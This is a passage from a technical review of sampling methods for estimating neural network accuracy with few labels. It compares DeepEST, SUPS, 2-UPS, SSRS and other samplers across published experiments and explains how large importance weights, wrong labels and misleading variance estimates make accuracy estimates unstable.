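The expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure of calibration, largely misses this. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. For the example pool, the ECE is only 0.009, or less than one percentage point. The near-certain inputs fail about ten times as often as their scores imply, 0.058% of the time instead of 0.006%. That difference adds almost nothing to the average, but the weights are affected by the ratio of the two rates, not their difference.

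A score can also have a very high ECE and still produce moderate weights. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each one. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, but the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates were still useful for deciding which problems to try first.

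If a tester used the stated chance of failure as a risk score here, the scores would range from 0.1 to 0.5 with a mean of 0.383. No weight could exceed 0.383/0.1, or about 3.8. The model's predictions of its own ability were badly wrong, but none put the chance of failure near zero, so no single failure could dominate the accuracy estimate.

This may also help explain why *DeepSample* (Guerriero et al.) found DSA and LSA more robust than confidence on MNIST. The paper attributes the difference to how well these scores represent inputs near the training data. But the samplers also found far fewer failures with DSA and LSA, which suggests that selection was less uneven and the weights were smaller.

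### When a smaller model chooses the questions

Liu and colleagues ran into the problem of proportion when they used a smaller stand-in model to choose questions for a larger generative language model. They weighted the results with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), whose weights are close to the usual 1/(Nπ) when the sample is small compared with the pool.

Their first risk score was the stand-in model's uncertainty about each successive piece of text in its answer, averaged over the answer. Sampling by this score did no better than uniform sampling, and they identified two reasons. The score rises when an answer can be worded in several ways, even if the model is sure of the answer. The models were also overconfident, so most of the scores fell in a narrow range near zero.

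They then tried semantic entropy, which deals with the first problem. The stand-in answers each question ten times, and the score is

−Σ q log q, summed over the different answers,

where q is the share of the ten attempts that gave that answer. With 100 labels, this did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks either. Liu and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in the huge weights on questions that the stand-in found easy and the target model found hard. They call such mismatches "systematic rather than rare".

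Judging by the formula, the worst weights probably come from questions on which all ten attempts agree. These questions score exactly zero, and they made up a "non-trivial fraction" of the total. Scores for the other questions vary only about sevenfold, from 0.33 when nine attempts agree to 2.30 when all ten differ. A sampler that followed the score strictly could never pick a question that scored zero. Adding a small constant to the score would make selection possible, but the smaller the constant, the larger the weights. Ten identical answers from a small model are also weak evidence that a larger model will answer correctly.

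The failure to beat uniform sampling doesn't prove this diagnosis, because even a perfectly calibrated score gives no improvement on right-or-wrong results if selection is proportional to risk. Better evidence is that the two models' uncertainties were only moderately correlated and their confidence differed sharply on a substantial number of questions. Berrada and colleagues usually beat random sampling with LURE, but not on right-or-wrong results.

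### Wrong labels

A tester records a failure whenever the prediction differs from the label. Labels are sometimes wrong, so some correct predictions count as failures. If the network was almost certain of such a prediction, the false failure also has a very large weight.

This happened to Berrada and colleagues on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their method performed poorly when a large model selected sentences for its own evaluation. They examined the 136 sentences for which the model gave the recorded label a probability below about 5%, and 67% had the wrong label. Of the 45 sentences below about 0.7%, 75% had the wrong label. Removing all 136 from the pool solved the problem.

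The accuracy estimate for a model a tenth of the size had stayed stable despite the same wrong labels. That model was probably less certain about these sentences, so the sampler would have given them higher selection probabilities and smaller weights. In a real test, the tester can't remove such inputs beforehand because the labels don't exist yet.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how common wrong labels are. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, then asked five people to check each flagged label, or a sample of the flagged labels in the largest sets.

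| Test set | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| CIFAR100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |

These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the models did not flag. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the labels were wrong, twice the earlier figure, after trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A third of the images also showed objects from more than one class, so a network can correctly name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong.

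Not every confident disagreement is a labelling mistake. On MNIST, only 15 of the 100 labels that Northcutt and colleagues flagged were wrong. But even at MNIST's low label error rate, the example pool would contain 15 wrong labels. If these were spread evenly over the correctly classified inputs, about 13 would fall in the near-certain group. That group has only five real failures, so wrong labels would cause about 72% of the 85.5-point jumps under SUPS.

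These 15 errors raise the measured failure rate from 1% to 1.15% under any unbiased method. They raise the standard error of simple random sampling only from 0.70 to 0.75 percentage points, but that of SUPS from 2.2 to 4.0.

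## What the experiments found

Four experimental studies published between 2021 and 2026 compare these samplers. The researchers already had every label in their pools, so they could check each estimate against the true accuracy. All four studies ran each sampler 30 times per network and focused on a budget of 200 labels.

| Year | Task | Networks | Accuracy of the classifiers | Samplers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
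| 2021 | Digits and photographs | 5 | 70–99% | 6, including four DeepEST variants |
| 2024 | Digits, photographs and steering a car | 11 | 57–95% | 8 |
| 2025 | Film reviews | 1, on three pools | 89–92% | 7 |
| 2026 | Program code | 17 | 42–99% | 13 |

As tests of neural networks, the first two studies are now mostly of historical interest. The largest network in the 2024 study had 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The first two studies are still informative about the samplers, because the samplers use only risk scores and labels. But only three networks in the four studies are at least 98% accurate, so most of the results come from pools where failures are much more common than in the example pool.

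### DeepEST on five image classifiers

In the DeepEST paper, Guerriero and colleagues used five pairings of a network with a pool of 10,000 images. The table shows two of the four DeepEST variants, one using confidence and one combining confidence with DSA. Precision is again relative to simple random sampling, and higher values are better.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Failures, random | Failures, confidence | Failures, combined | Precision, confidence | Precision, combined |
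|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR10 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

(The caption of the paper's own results table swaps the symbols for failures and precision. The figures here follow the definitions in its text, which agree with the failure counts.)

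The confidence variant lost the most precision on VGG16 with CIFAR10. The variation in the number of failures across random samples implies an RMSE of about 1.7 percentage points for random sampling, so the confidence variant's RMSE was about 4.5 points. A tester using the confidence variant could easily get an estimate of 89% or 98% for a network that is 93.6% accurate.

Thirty runs give only rough estimates of these ratios. If two samplers had equally large, normally distributed errors, about one comparison in 20 would give a ratio below 0.48 or above 2.07. The ratios of 0.81, 0.63 and 0.63 are too close to 1 to be strong evidence of a difference on their own, but if the samplers' errors were equally large, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of all five ratios falling below 1.

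The figure of 16.8 is partly due to an unlucky set of random samples. The number of failures among 200 random inputs from that pool should have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.0132 × 0.9868) = 1.6, but in the 30 runs it was 2.1. Random sampling therefore had a mean squared error about 1.6 times its theoretical value. Measured against the theoretical value, the combined variant was still about ten times as precise as random sampling.

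The combined variant may have done so well on MNIST because its links reach more inputs than the confidence variant's, which should leave fewer failures out of reach. Its links lead to inputs for which the confidence multiplied by 1 minus the rescaled DSA is below 0.7. This product can't exceed the confidence, so the links reach every input that the confidence variant's links reach, plus others whose activation traces are unusual.

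The size of the errors supports this. On LeNet5, the combined variant had an RMSE of about 0.25 points over 30 runs. A failure outside the linked group would have added about 2.5 points, and even one would have raised the RMSE to at least 0.4, so the runs apparently included none. They included about 1,200 uniform draws. If 25 or more of the network's 132 failures had been outside the group, the chance of missing them all would have been at most 5%, so most of the failures were probably inside it. On the two VGG16 networks, where confidence separates failures less well, more of the failures were probably outside the group.

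Guerriero and colleagues report that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing methods, but that range describes the better variants on the accurate networks. On CIFAR100, even the confidence variant found only 2.3 times as many as random sampling.

The results also depended on the number of labels. On ConvNet5, the combined variant's advantage in precision was greatest with the fewest labels, but on the CIFAR100 network, with 50 or 100 labels, it was less precise than random sampling. The confidence variant found the most failures on ConvNet5 when there were few labels. The DSA variant overtook it at 400 and 800 labels, after the confidence variant had already found most of the low-confidence failures.

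CES, the sampler that tries to imitate the whole pool and gives every failure a weight of 1, also overestimated accuracy in these runs. On ConvNet12, samples of 200 should contain 38.7 failures on average, but the CES samples averaged 33.8, which raised the accuracy estimate by about 2.5 points. The average over 30 runs has a standard error of only 0.7 failures, so the difference is almost certainly bias. CES also overestimated accuracy on LeNet5 and on the CIFAR100 network, by nearly three standard errors each. Its estimates on ConvNet12 varied less than those from random sampling, so its mean squared error did not reveal the bias.

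Guerriero and colleagues say that random sampling also tends to overestimate accuracy. On the CIFAR100 network it overestimated by about 0.9 points on average, but that is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

### Eight samplers on eleven networks

For *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues trained nine image classifiers and two networks that predict a car's steering angle. They tested eight samplers with budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, in 33,000 runs altogether. They kept most of the MNIST images for the pool and trained the digit classifiers on only 7,000, partly because published accuracies often overstate how well networks do on new data. These classifiers were therefore 90% to 95% accurate.

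The table gives the number of failures found with 200 labels, averaged over three networks for each image dataset. Simple random sampling and CES don't use a risk score, so their MNIST figures are the same in both columns.

| Sampler | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, DSA | CIFAR10, confidence | CIFAR100, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | 15.6 | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
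| GBS | 28.2 | 20.3 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| SSRS | 38.4 | 21.7 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| RHC-S | 70.6 | 23.9 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| SUPS | 69.8 | 24.7 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| 2-UPS | 69.5 | 25.2 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 73.0 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

SUPS found nearly five times as many failures as random sampling on MNIST, but less than twice as many on CIFAR100, where about 40% of inputs are failures. CES found too few failures on CIFAR100, as it had in 2021. With DSA as the score, DeepEST found about three times as many failures as SUPS. SUPS draws inputs from the whole range of scores, while DeepEST's links lead only to inputs with the highest scores.

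DeepEST and 2-UPS gave the worst accuracy estimates, but in different ways. On the MNIST network with 90.3% accuracy, 2-UPS had by far the largest RMSE when confidence was the score, but its RMedSE was similar to that of the other samplers. A few very bad runs caused the difference. Guerriero and colleagues attributed these runs to failures with misleading scores, which the estimator can't balance within the budget.

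The outliers were worse on CIFAR10. For one network, the scale of the error chart runs to 70 percentage points. If one run out of 30 caused an RMSE of 60 points, its accuracy estimate must have been off by 60 × √30, or about 330 points, which would put it far outside the range from 0 to 100%.

With LSA on one MNIST network and DSA on another, 2-UPS was still inaccurate, but its RMSE and RMedSE were close, so its errors did not come from a few outliers. For the steering networks, RMSE and RMedSE measure the error in the estimated mean squared error of the steering angle. The typical run on these networks was also poor when LSA was the risk score. On one network, the RMedSE was 4.2% for 2-UPS and 3.2% for DeepEST, compared with 0.4% for SSRS. On the other, it was 2.1% for 2-UPS and 3.9% for DeepEST, compared with 0.4% for SUPS.

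Dunn's test, which the study used to assess significance, can fail to detect the kind of instability that 2-UPS showed on the first MNIST network, because it compares the ranks of the errors rather than their sizes. A largest error of 300 points counts no more than a largest error of 30. On that network, DeepEST was significantly worse than the other samplers by this test, but 2-UPS was not. One would expect this result if DeepEST often makes moderate errors and 2-UPS occasionally makes very large ones.

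Guerriero and colleagues recommend SSRS for precise estimates because it ranked in the top three samplers in 22 of 24 comparisons of error. They recommend SUPS and RHC-S for balancing precision with finding failures. Their comparison of risk scores is also consistent with a conflict between these two goals. Sampling with confidence as the risk score found the most failures in 243 of 270 configurations but gave the lowest RMSE in only 73, while sampling with DSA gave the lowest RMSE in 112.

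### Why 50 labels can appear to beat 800

Sixteen times as many labels should cut an unbiased estimator's RMSE to a quarter. In *DeepSample*, however, Guerriero and colleagues report five cases in which the RMSE was lower with 50 labels than with 800:

- 2-UPS with confidence, on two MNIST networks
- 2-UPS with DSA, on one CIFAR100 network
- SUPS with confidence, on one CIFAR100 network
- CES, on one CIFAR100 network

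The paper calls these five cases "inversions" and treats them as convergence problems. They occurred among the 180 combinations of sampler, score and image classifier. None occurred among the 40 combinations for the steering networks.

Chance can't explain these reversals, in which fewer labels gave a lower error. If the errors were roughly normal, the chance that 30 runs at each budget would reverse a sixteenfold difference in mean squared error is negligible, and 400 labels would beat 800 about 3% of the time. Yet 20 of the 180 combinations had their lowest RMSE below 800 labels, several times as many as chance would produce. Simple random sampling always had its lowest RMSE at 800 labels.

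Rare jumps could explain the four inversions for 2-UPS and SUPS. Guerriero and colleagues do not make this argument, but the example pool shows how it would work. Suppose researchers send 95% of the draws to the flagged inputs and repeat the experiment 30 times with 50 labels. That makes 1,500 draws, each with a 0.026% chance of finding an unflagged failure. The chance that all 30 runs miss every unflagged failure is

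(1 − 0.00026)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

In that case, the estimates all fall close to 99.5%, and the researchers measure an RMSE of about 0.55 points, although the true RMSE is 4.4 points.

| Labels per run | Chance that 30 runs contain no jump | RMSE measured without a jump | True RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 0.55 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 45% | 0.52 points | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 21% | 0.51 points | 2.2 points |
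| 400 | 4% | 0.51 points | 1.5 points |
| 800 | 0.2% | 0.50 points | 1.1 points |

With 800 labels, about six of the 30 runs contain an unflagged failure, and the measured RMSE is usually close to the true value of 1.1. In about two experiments out of three, the researchers would therefore conclude that increasing the budget from 50 labels to 800 had roughly doubled the error, when the true error had fallen to a quarter of its earlier value. The larger budget looks worse because the runs now include enough draws for the jumps to appear.

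In the remaining third of experiments, at least one of the 50-label runs contains a jump of 38 points, and the measured RMSE is 6.9 points or more. Any set of 30 runs at this budget would give an RMSE that is much too low or much too high, rather than one near 4.4.

This explanation fits the inversions fairly well. Three of the four used confidence, which selected inputs most unevenly on these networks, and 2-UPS had the most visible outliers. This fit doesn't prove that the same thing happened in *DeepSample*, because its networks were much less accurate than the one in the example.

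The inversion for CES needs another explanation, because its failures always have a weight of 1. A likely cause is bias that grows with the budget. If the study used the original settings, CES starts with 30 random inputs, which make up 60% of a sample of 50 but less than 4% of a sample of 800, so matching neuron outputs has much more influence on the larger sample. The 2021 experiments also suggest this, as the CES estimates for the CIFAR100 network began to diverge when the budget rose from 200 to 800.

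### A sentiment classifier on three pools

In their 2025 study, Asgari and colleagues applied seven of the samplers to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used three pools, with 1,821 inputs (SST-2), 3,000 inputs and 50,000 inputs (IMDb). The risk scores were confidence and entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the probabilities of the classes. These are the average numbers of failures found with 200 labels on the smallest and largest pools:

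| Sampler | SST-2, confidence | SST-2, entropy | IMDb, confidence | IMDb, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 16.7 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
| GBS | 18.2 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 22.0 |
| 2-UPS | 16.6 | 3.5 | 23.5 | 9.2 |
| RHC-S | 13.3 | 49.8 | 18.7 | 70.1 |
| DeepEST | 35.9 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| SSRS | 70.0 | 70.7 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| SUPS | 85.3 | 70.2 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

Asgari and colleagues report the errors as charts and rankings. Random sampling and GBS were among the most accurate with both scores. SSRS was clearly the least accurate, even though it had been the best choice for precise estimates in *DeepSample*. On SST-2 with confidence as the score, 2-UPS had the lowest RMSE. Every sampler had a lower error with 800 labels than with 50.

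The result for 2-UPS is less impressive than it looks, because with confidence as the score it found almost exactly as many failures as random sampling, so it barely targeted them. With entropy, it found far fewer than random sampling. RHC-S found slightly fewer failures than random sampling with confidence, but about three times as many with entropy.

These reversals are strange, because when there are only two classes, entropy always rises as confidence falls, so the two measures rank inputs identically. One possible explanation is that some samplers used the confidence itself as the score instead of 1 minus the confidence. Confidence only varies between 0.5 and 1 here, so RHC-S would then sample almost uniformly, with a slight preference for safe inputs. It would find somewhat fewer failures than random sampling, as it did on all three pools. A different mistake would have to explain the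 entropy result for 2-UPS. Until someone settles this, the rankings of these two samplers are weak evidence about the methods.

A more natural explanation for the high error of SSRS is that it gives a cluster few labels when the scores within it are similar. A text classifier is often almost certain of most of its answers, so SSRS would give few labels to a large cluster of confident predictions. On SST-2, with confidence as the score, it found 70.0 of roughly 141 failures with 200 labels, and the standard deviation over the runs was only 0.8. With 800 labels it found only 74.6. It had apparently labelled nearly all the uncertain reviews in every run but still missed most of the confident failures.

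The SUPS counts include repeats. With 800 draws on SST-2, SUPS recorded an average of 350.5 failures in a pool that contains only about 141. With 200 draws, its 85.3 failures cover at most about 64 different reviews on average, so SSRS probably gave the tester more distinct failures to study. Repeats matter less on the full IMDb pool, which contains about 5,500 failures.

### Seventeen code models

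The 2026 replication by Asgari and colleagues covers three tasks: clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing), vulnerability detection (finding security holes) and technical debt prediction (finding maintenance problems that programmers have acknowledged). The pools contain 415,416 inputs for clone detection, 2,732 for vulnerability detection and 1,255 for technical debt prediction. The table gives the error in percentage points and the number of failures found, with 200 labels and confidence as the risk score.

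| Sampler | Clones, RMSE | Clones, failures | Vulnerabilities, RMSE | Vulnerabilities, failures | Debt, RMSE | Debt, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2.5 | 40.6 | 3.4 | 77.0 | 3.4 | 79.8 |
| KCenterHT | 1.9 | 41.7 | 3.1 | 75.7 | 2.8 | 80.2 |
| SUPS | 2.6 | 44.5 | 3.7 | 83.0 | 3.2 | 88.8 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 76.3 | 8.5 | 94.8 | 8.2 | 101.8 |
| 2-UPS | 7.7 | 51.7 | 6.9 | 90.6 | 11.0 | 100.1 |
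| RHC-S | 9.1 | 83.4 | 12.5 | 92.1 | 11.7 | 101.9 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but the random-sampling results for clone detection match the *mean* and standard deviation over the three networks. Those networks are 99%, 75% and 66% accurate, so an average over them doesn't describe any one network well.

KCenterHT had the smallest errors. It spreads a set of centres as widely as possible over the range of risk scores, assigns each input to the nearest centre, and samples at random within each group. It found about as many failures as simple random sampling, whereas the three samplers with the largest errors found the most failures on every task.

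DeepEST's error on clone detection was 2.2 times that of random sampling, which is close to the worst its design allows. The average standard error over the three clone detectors was 5.6 points, and it would be 6.1 if every failure had the maximum weight of about 5. The size of the pool probably explains the high error. DeepEST directs four-fifths of its draws to the highest-risk inputs, but two of the three detectors misclassify more than 100,000 of the pool's 415,416 inputs. Many of these failures probably lie outside the highest-risk group, where each has the maximum weight.

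One clone detector probably accounts for most of the error of 2-UPS. The error averaged 7.7 points over three networks, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If two of the networks had similar errors, those errors were about 2 points each and the third was about 19. When 2-UPS used DSA instead of confidence, the average error was 2.0 points.

On clone detection, SUPS was as accurate as random sampling but found only a tenth more failures. *DeepSample* reported that on MNIST it found nearly five times as many failures as random sampling. SUPS apparently sampled the clone pool almost evenly, so its small error there is weak evidence of how stable its estimates are when it heavily targets failures.

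RHC-S produced the most puzzling result. It was steady in 2024, but here its error was about three and a half times that of random sampling on every task. SUPS used the same risk scores and did well, so the error is hard to attribute to the scores being less reliable for code than for images. In a large pool, the two samplers should also behave almost identically. They found similar numbers of failures on MNIST in *DeepSample* (70.6 and 69.8), but very different numbers in the clone study (83.4 and 44.5).

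A difference in the algorithm is more likely. Asgari and colleagues describe RHC-S as drawing inputs without repeats according to their scores, and do not mention the random groups that define the original method. Without those groups, the original weights would not match the actual chances of selection, and the estimate would be biased. The failure counts also suggest much more concentrated sampling. They varied so little between the three clone detectors that RHC-S must have found at least 78 failures even on the network that is 99% accurate. The results therefore probably show a problem with this version of RHC-S, and are not good evidence against the original method.

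### One sampler with two almost identical scores

The clone detection results in the replication by Asgari and colleagues also include an accidental test of how much 30 runs can reveal. They tried systematic sampling with two risk scores, confidence and DeepGini. DeepGini is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. With two classes, and with χ for 1 − confidence, it equals

1 − (1 − χ)² − χ² = 2χ(1 − χ).

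Since χ is at most 0.5, DeepGini is between one and two times χ. Switching from one score to the other can therefore change an input's selection probability by at most a factor of two, so the true standard errors should differ by at most a factor of about 1.4. The measured averages, however, were 4.8 points with confidence and 34.9 points with DeepGini.

Chance probably explains most of this sevenfold gap, although rounding of scores very close to zero may have added to it. The DeepGini figure is an average over three networks, with a standard deviation of 56.8 points. If two of the networks had similar errors, the third had an RMSE of about 100 points, and a single run that missed by about 550 points could produce an RMSE that large. Asgari and colleagues also tried a normalised estimator with the same sampling design, and its errors with the two scores were much closer to each other, at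 6.8 points with confidence and 6.3 with DeepGini.

Researchers who have all the labels can calculate the variance exactly, instead of estimating it from 30 runs, for samplers such as SUPS that have fixed selection probabilities and allow repeats. They set p to 1 for every failure and 0 for every other input in the general variance formula. This accounts for every near-certain failure, whether or not any run draws it. For samplers whose probabilities change during a run, researchers can run thousands of repetitions, since these require no new labels. Even that may not be enough, though. In the three-part example pool, SUPS finds a near-certain failure only once in 1,700 runs, so 1,000 repetitions would have only a 44% chance of including even one 85.5-point jump.

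## How many labels are needed and how to tell whether an estimate has settled

A tester who pays for labels has to judge from a single run whether the estimate has settled. Under a failure-seeking sampler, the running estimate is flat most of the time, including just before a jump, so flatness is a poor reason to stop.

A more useful definition of "settled" specifies a margin of error and a confidence level. For example, an estimate could count as settled when a method that is right in at least 95% of runs, whatever the pool contains, places it within one percentage point of the true accuracy. In the example pool, about 95% of the aggressive sampler's runs end within one point of the true accuracy after only 200 draws, but most would give the same estimate if the true accuracy were 97%.

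A typical run has labelled about ten unflagged inputs and found no failures among them. If 26% of the unflagged group were failures, ten correct predictions in a row would still occur 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, the accuracy could be as low as about 75%. A random sample of 200 with two failures constrains the accuracy much more tightly, with a 95% Wilson interval from 96.4% to 99.7%.

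### Budgets for the example pool

To reach a given standard error, the tester needs

n = (variance of one draw)/(standard error)².

One random draw has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.0099/0.01² = 99 labels. The general variance formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Sampling | Draws for a standard error of 1 point | Draws for 0.5 points |
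|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 71 | 283 |
| Simple random | 99 | 396 |
| 95% of draws flagged | about 950 | about 3,800 |
| 99% of draws flagged | about 4,750 | about 19,000 |

A standard error of one point is loose for this network, because the failure rate is itself only one point. It is also a poor guide to a single run, because after 950 draws with the 95% sampler, 78% of runs still contain no unflagged failure. The standard error has fallen to one point mainly because drawing such a failure by then adds only two points to the estimate.

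Suppose the tester wants a 95% chance of finding at least one unflagged failure. Each draw finds one with probability 0.000263, so the tester needs

(1 − 0.000263)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 11,400. That is more draws than there are inputs in the pool, and the sampler would have drawn each flagged input more than 20 times on average.

Those repeats need no new labels if the tester keeps the old ones, so the sampler needs fewer labels than draws. The 950 draws in the table include only about 465 different inputs, which is still nearly five times the 99 that random sampling needs.

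A sampler that never repeats an input would run out of flagged inputs after about 526 labels, and every later label would go to the unflagged group. About 550 unflagged labels give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 failures in that group, so the total is about 1,050 labels instead of 11,400 draws. Simple random sampling without repeats requires about 580 labels for the same chance. With 1,050 labels, the two methods are about equally precise: the standard error is 0.28 points if the tester labels every flagged input and estimates the two groups separately, and 0.29 points with a random sample.

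At 200 labels, ruling out repeats changes very little. The LURE weights that Berrada and colleagues use show why. For the input labelled at step m, with selection probability q at that step, the weight is

1 + (N − n)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ).

An unflagged input drawn first has a weight of 19 under the ordinary formula. With LURE, its weight is 18.6 if the tester labels 200 inputs and 10 if they label 5,000. If they label the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

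### Turning measured precision into labels

If variance falls as 1/n, a sampler with half the precision of random sampling needs twice as many labels, so the label multiplier is 1 divided by the relative precision. Based on the figures in the DeepEST paper by Guerriero and colleagues, the confidence variant needed about 1.2 times as many labels as random sampling on ConvNet5, 1.6 times on LeNet5 and ConvNet12, 3.3 times on VGG16 with CIFAR100, and 7.2 times on VGG16 with CIFAR10. In that last case, a tester would need about 1,450 labels to match the precision of 200 random ones.

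These multipliers are rough. With 30 runs per sampler, and assuming normal errors, the 7.2 could easily be anything from 3.5 to 15.

The 1/n assumption is exact for a sampler that allows repeats and has fixed selection probabilities, which DeepEST is not. DeepEST probably ran out of low-confidence inputs on ConvNet5. If so, its variance would then fall faster than 1/n, and the multiplier of 1.2 would be too high for larger budgets. A multiplier makes no sense for CES because CES is biased.

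The precision advantage also can't be extrapolated to much smaller samples. DeepEST's combined variant was 16.8 times as precise as random sampling on LeNet5, which would imply that 12 of its labels are worth 200 random ones. But with 12 labels, a single failure outside the high-risk group would add about 5/12, or 42 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate.

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues write of DeepEST that "more budget is needed to converge", but do not say how much more.

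### The sample size that importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a general answer in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They became interested after a question from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to estimate the number of paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves. His estimates fluctuated hugely during sampling, but an exact count later showed that the final estimate was surprisingly accurate.

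Their version for rare events applies directly to failure rates. Take each failure in the pool, divide its weight w by θ, take the logarithm, and average over all the failures. Call the result L. (It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between picking a failure uniformly and picking an input with the sampler.) The required number of draws is roughly

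e^L = (geometric mean of the failures' weights)/θ.

More precisely, with n = e^(L + t) draws for some t ≥ 0, the average relative error satisfies

E|θ̂/θ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P( log(w/θ) > L + t/2 ),

where P refers to a failure picked uniformly at random. There is a matching result for n = e^(L − t). If most failures have log(w/θ) close to L, a sample much smaller than e^L will probably give a failure rate that is far too low.

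Under simple random sampling, every weight is 1, so e^L = 1/θ = 100 draws. For the 95% sampler, half the failures have weight 0.053 and half have weight 19. Their geometric mean is √(0.053 × 19) = 1, so e^L is again 100, although this sampler needs almost ten times as many draws to reach the same standard error.

The theorem is correct but nearly useless here, because it determines the sample size only up to the typical spread of log(w/θ). In the example this spread is a factor of 19 in each direction, so the true requirement could be anywhere from about 5 draws to about 1,900. The upper bound on the error first becomes informative at 36,100 draws, where it guarantees an average relative error of at most 23%. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they didn't try to find the best error bounds, and their result is sharpest for large systems in which the logarithms cluster tightly around their mean,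 which doesn't happen when there are two very different kinds of failure.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with an exact condition. As the problem grows harder and n grows with it, θ̂/θ approaches 1 if and only if

w/(nθ) → 0 for a randomly chosen failure.

In words, the weight of a typical failure must be small compared with nθ. For simple random sampling, n must be much larger than 100. For the 95% sampler, half the failures have w = 19, so n must be much larger than 19/0.01 = 1,900. This matches the example much better. At 1,900 draws, 61% of runs still contain no unflagged failure, so the estimate is beginning to be usable but has not settled.

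Under random sampling, testers can judge an estimate by the number of failures found, because the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of that number. Beh and colleagues prove that this method can mislead under importance sampling, where the expected number of failures can grow without limit while the estimate stays wrong. The 95% sampler finds about 19 failures in 200 draws, which would mean a relative error of about 23% under random sampling, but its actual relative error is 218%.

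Beh and colleagues also studied a standard test case in which the best bell-shaped sampling distribution needs far fewer draws than random sampling to get close to the right answer. But the weights from that distribution have a very heavy tail, so Beh and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that random sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough draws to work.

### The false plateau

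None of these calculations is possible in a real test, because they require the weights of failures that the tester hasn't found. The usual substitute is to estimate the variance from the results so far:

v = (1/n) [ average of (weight·z)² − θ̂² ].

The computed standard error is the square root of v. It is misleadingly small until the sample includes an unflagged failure. After 200 draws, a typical run gives 0.11 points, when the true standard error is 2.18. Without such a failure, more draws make the computed figure even smaller.

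| Draws | Runs with no unflagged failure yet | Computed standard error in those runs | True standard error | How often a nominal 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.7% | 0.22 points | 4.4 points | 35% |
| 200 | 94.9% | 0.11 points | 2.2 points | 6.5% |
| 800 | 81% | 0.05 points | 1.1 points | 19% |
| 3,800 | 37% | 0.03 points | 0.5 points | 63% |

At 200 draws, the interval contains the true accuracy in the 5% of runs that have found an unflagged failure, and in about another 1% that have drawn unusually many flagged failures. Coverage is better at 50 draws only because the interval is wider. As the tester labels more inputs, the interval narrows around 99.5% and coverage drops sharply, then slowly recovers as more runs contain a jump.

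In the few runs that find an unflagged failure, the computed standard error jumps to about 9.5 points. A tester who stops when the computed error is small will therefore tend to stop in the runs where that error is wrong. The problem is milder with simple random sampling. The same kind of interval contains the true value in about 86% of runs, and nearly all the misses are runs that found no failures.

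Chatterjee and Diaconis call the observed variance v "fundamentally flawed" as a test of convergence, because a small v is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. They prove that for any tolerance ε there is a sample size at which v is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. That sample size depends only on ε and is the same for every sampler and every quantity of bounded size, even though actual convergence can take arbitrarily long.

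The theorem has little force at practical sample sizes, since for ε = 0.1 the guaranteed sample size is about 10³⁰³. The accompanying numerical example is more persuasive. It reweighted draws from the distribution of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity being estimated was exactly 1, so the computed standard deviation could be compared with the actual error. The standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, but the comparison showed that it was misleading.

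### Diagnostics that use only the weights

A tester knows every selection probability before collecting any labels, so they can check in advance for weights large enough to make the estimate unstable. The results do not show this risk.

The effective sample size is

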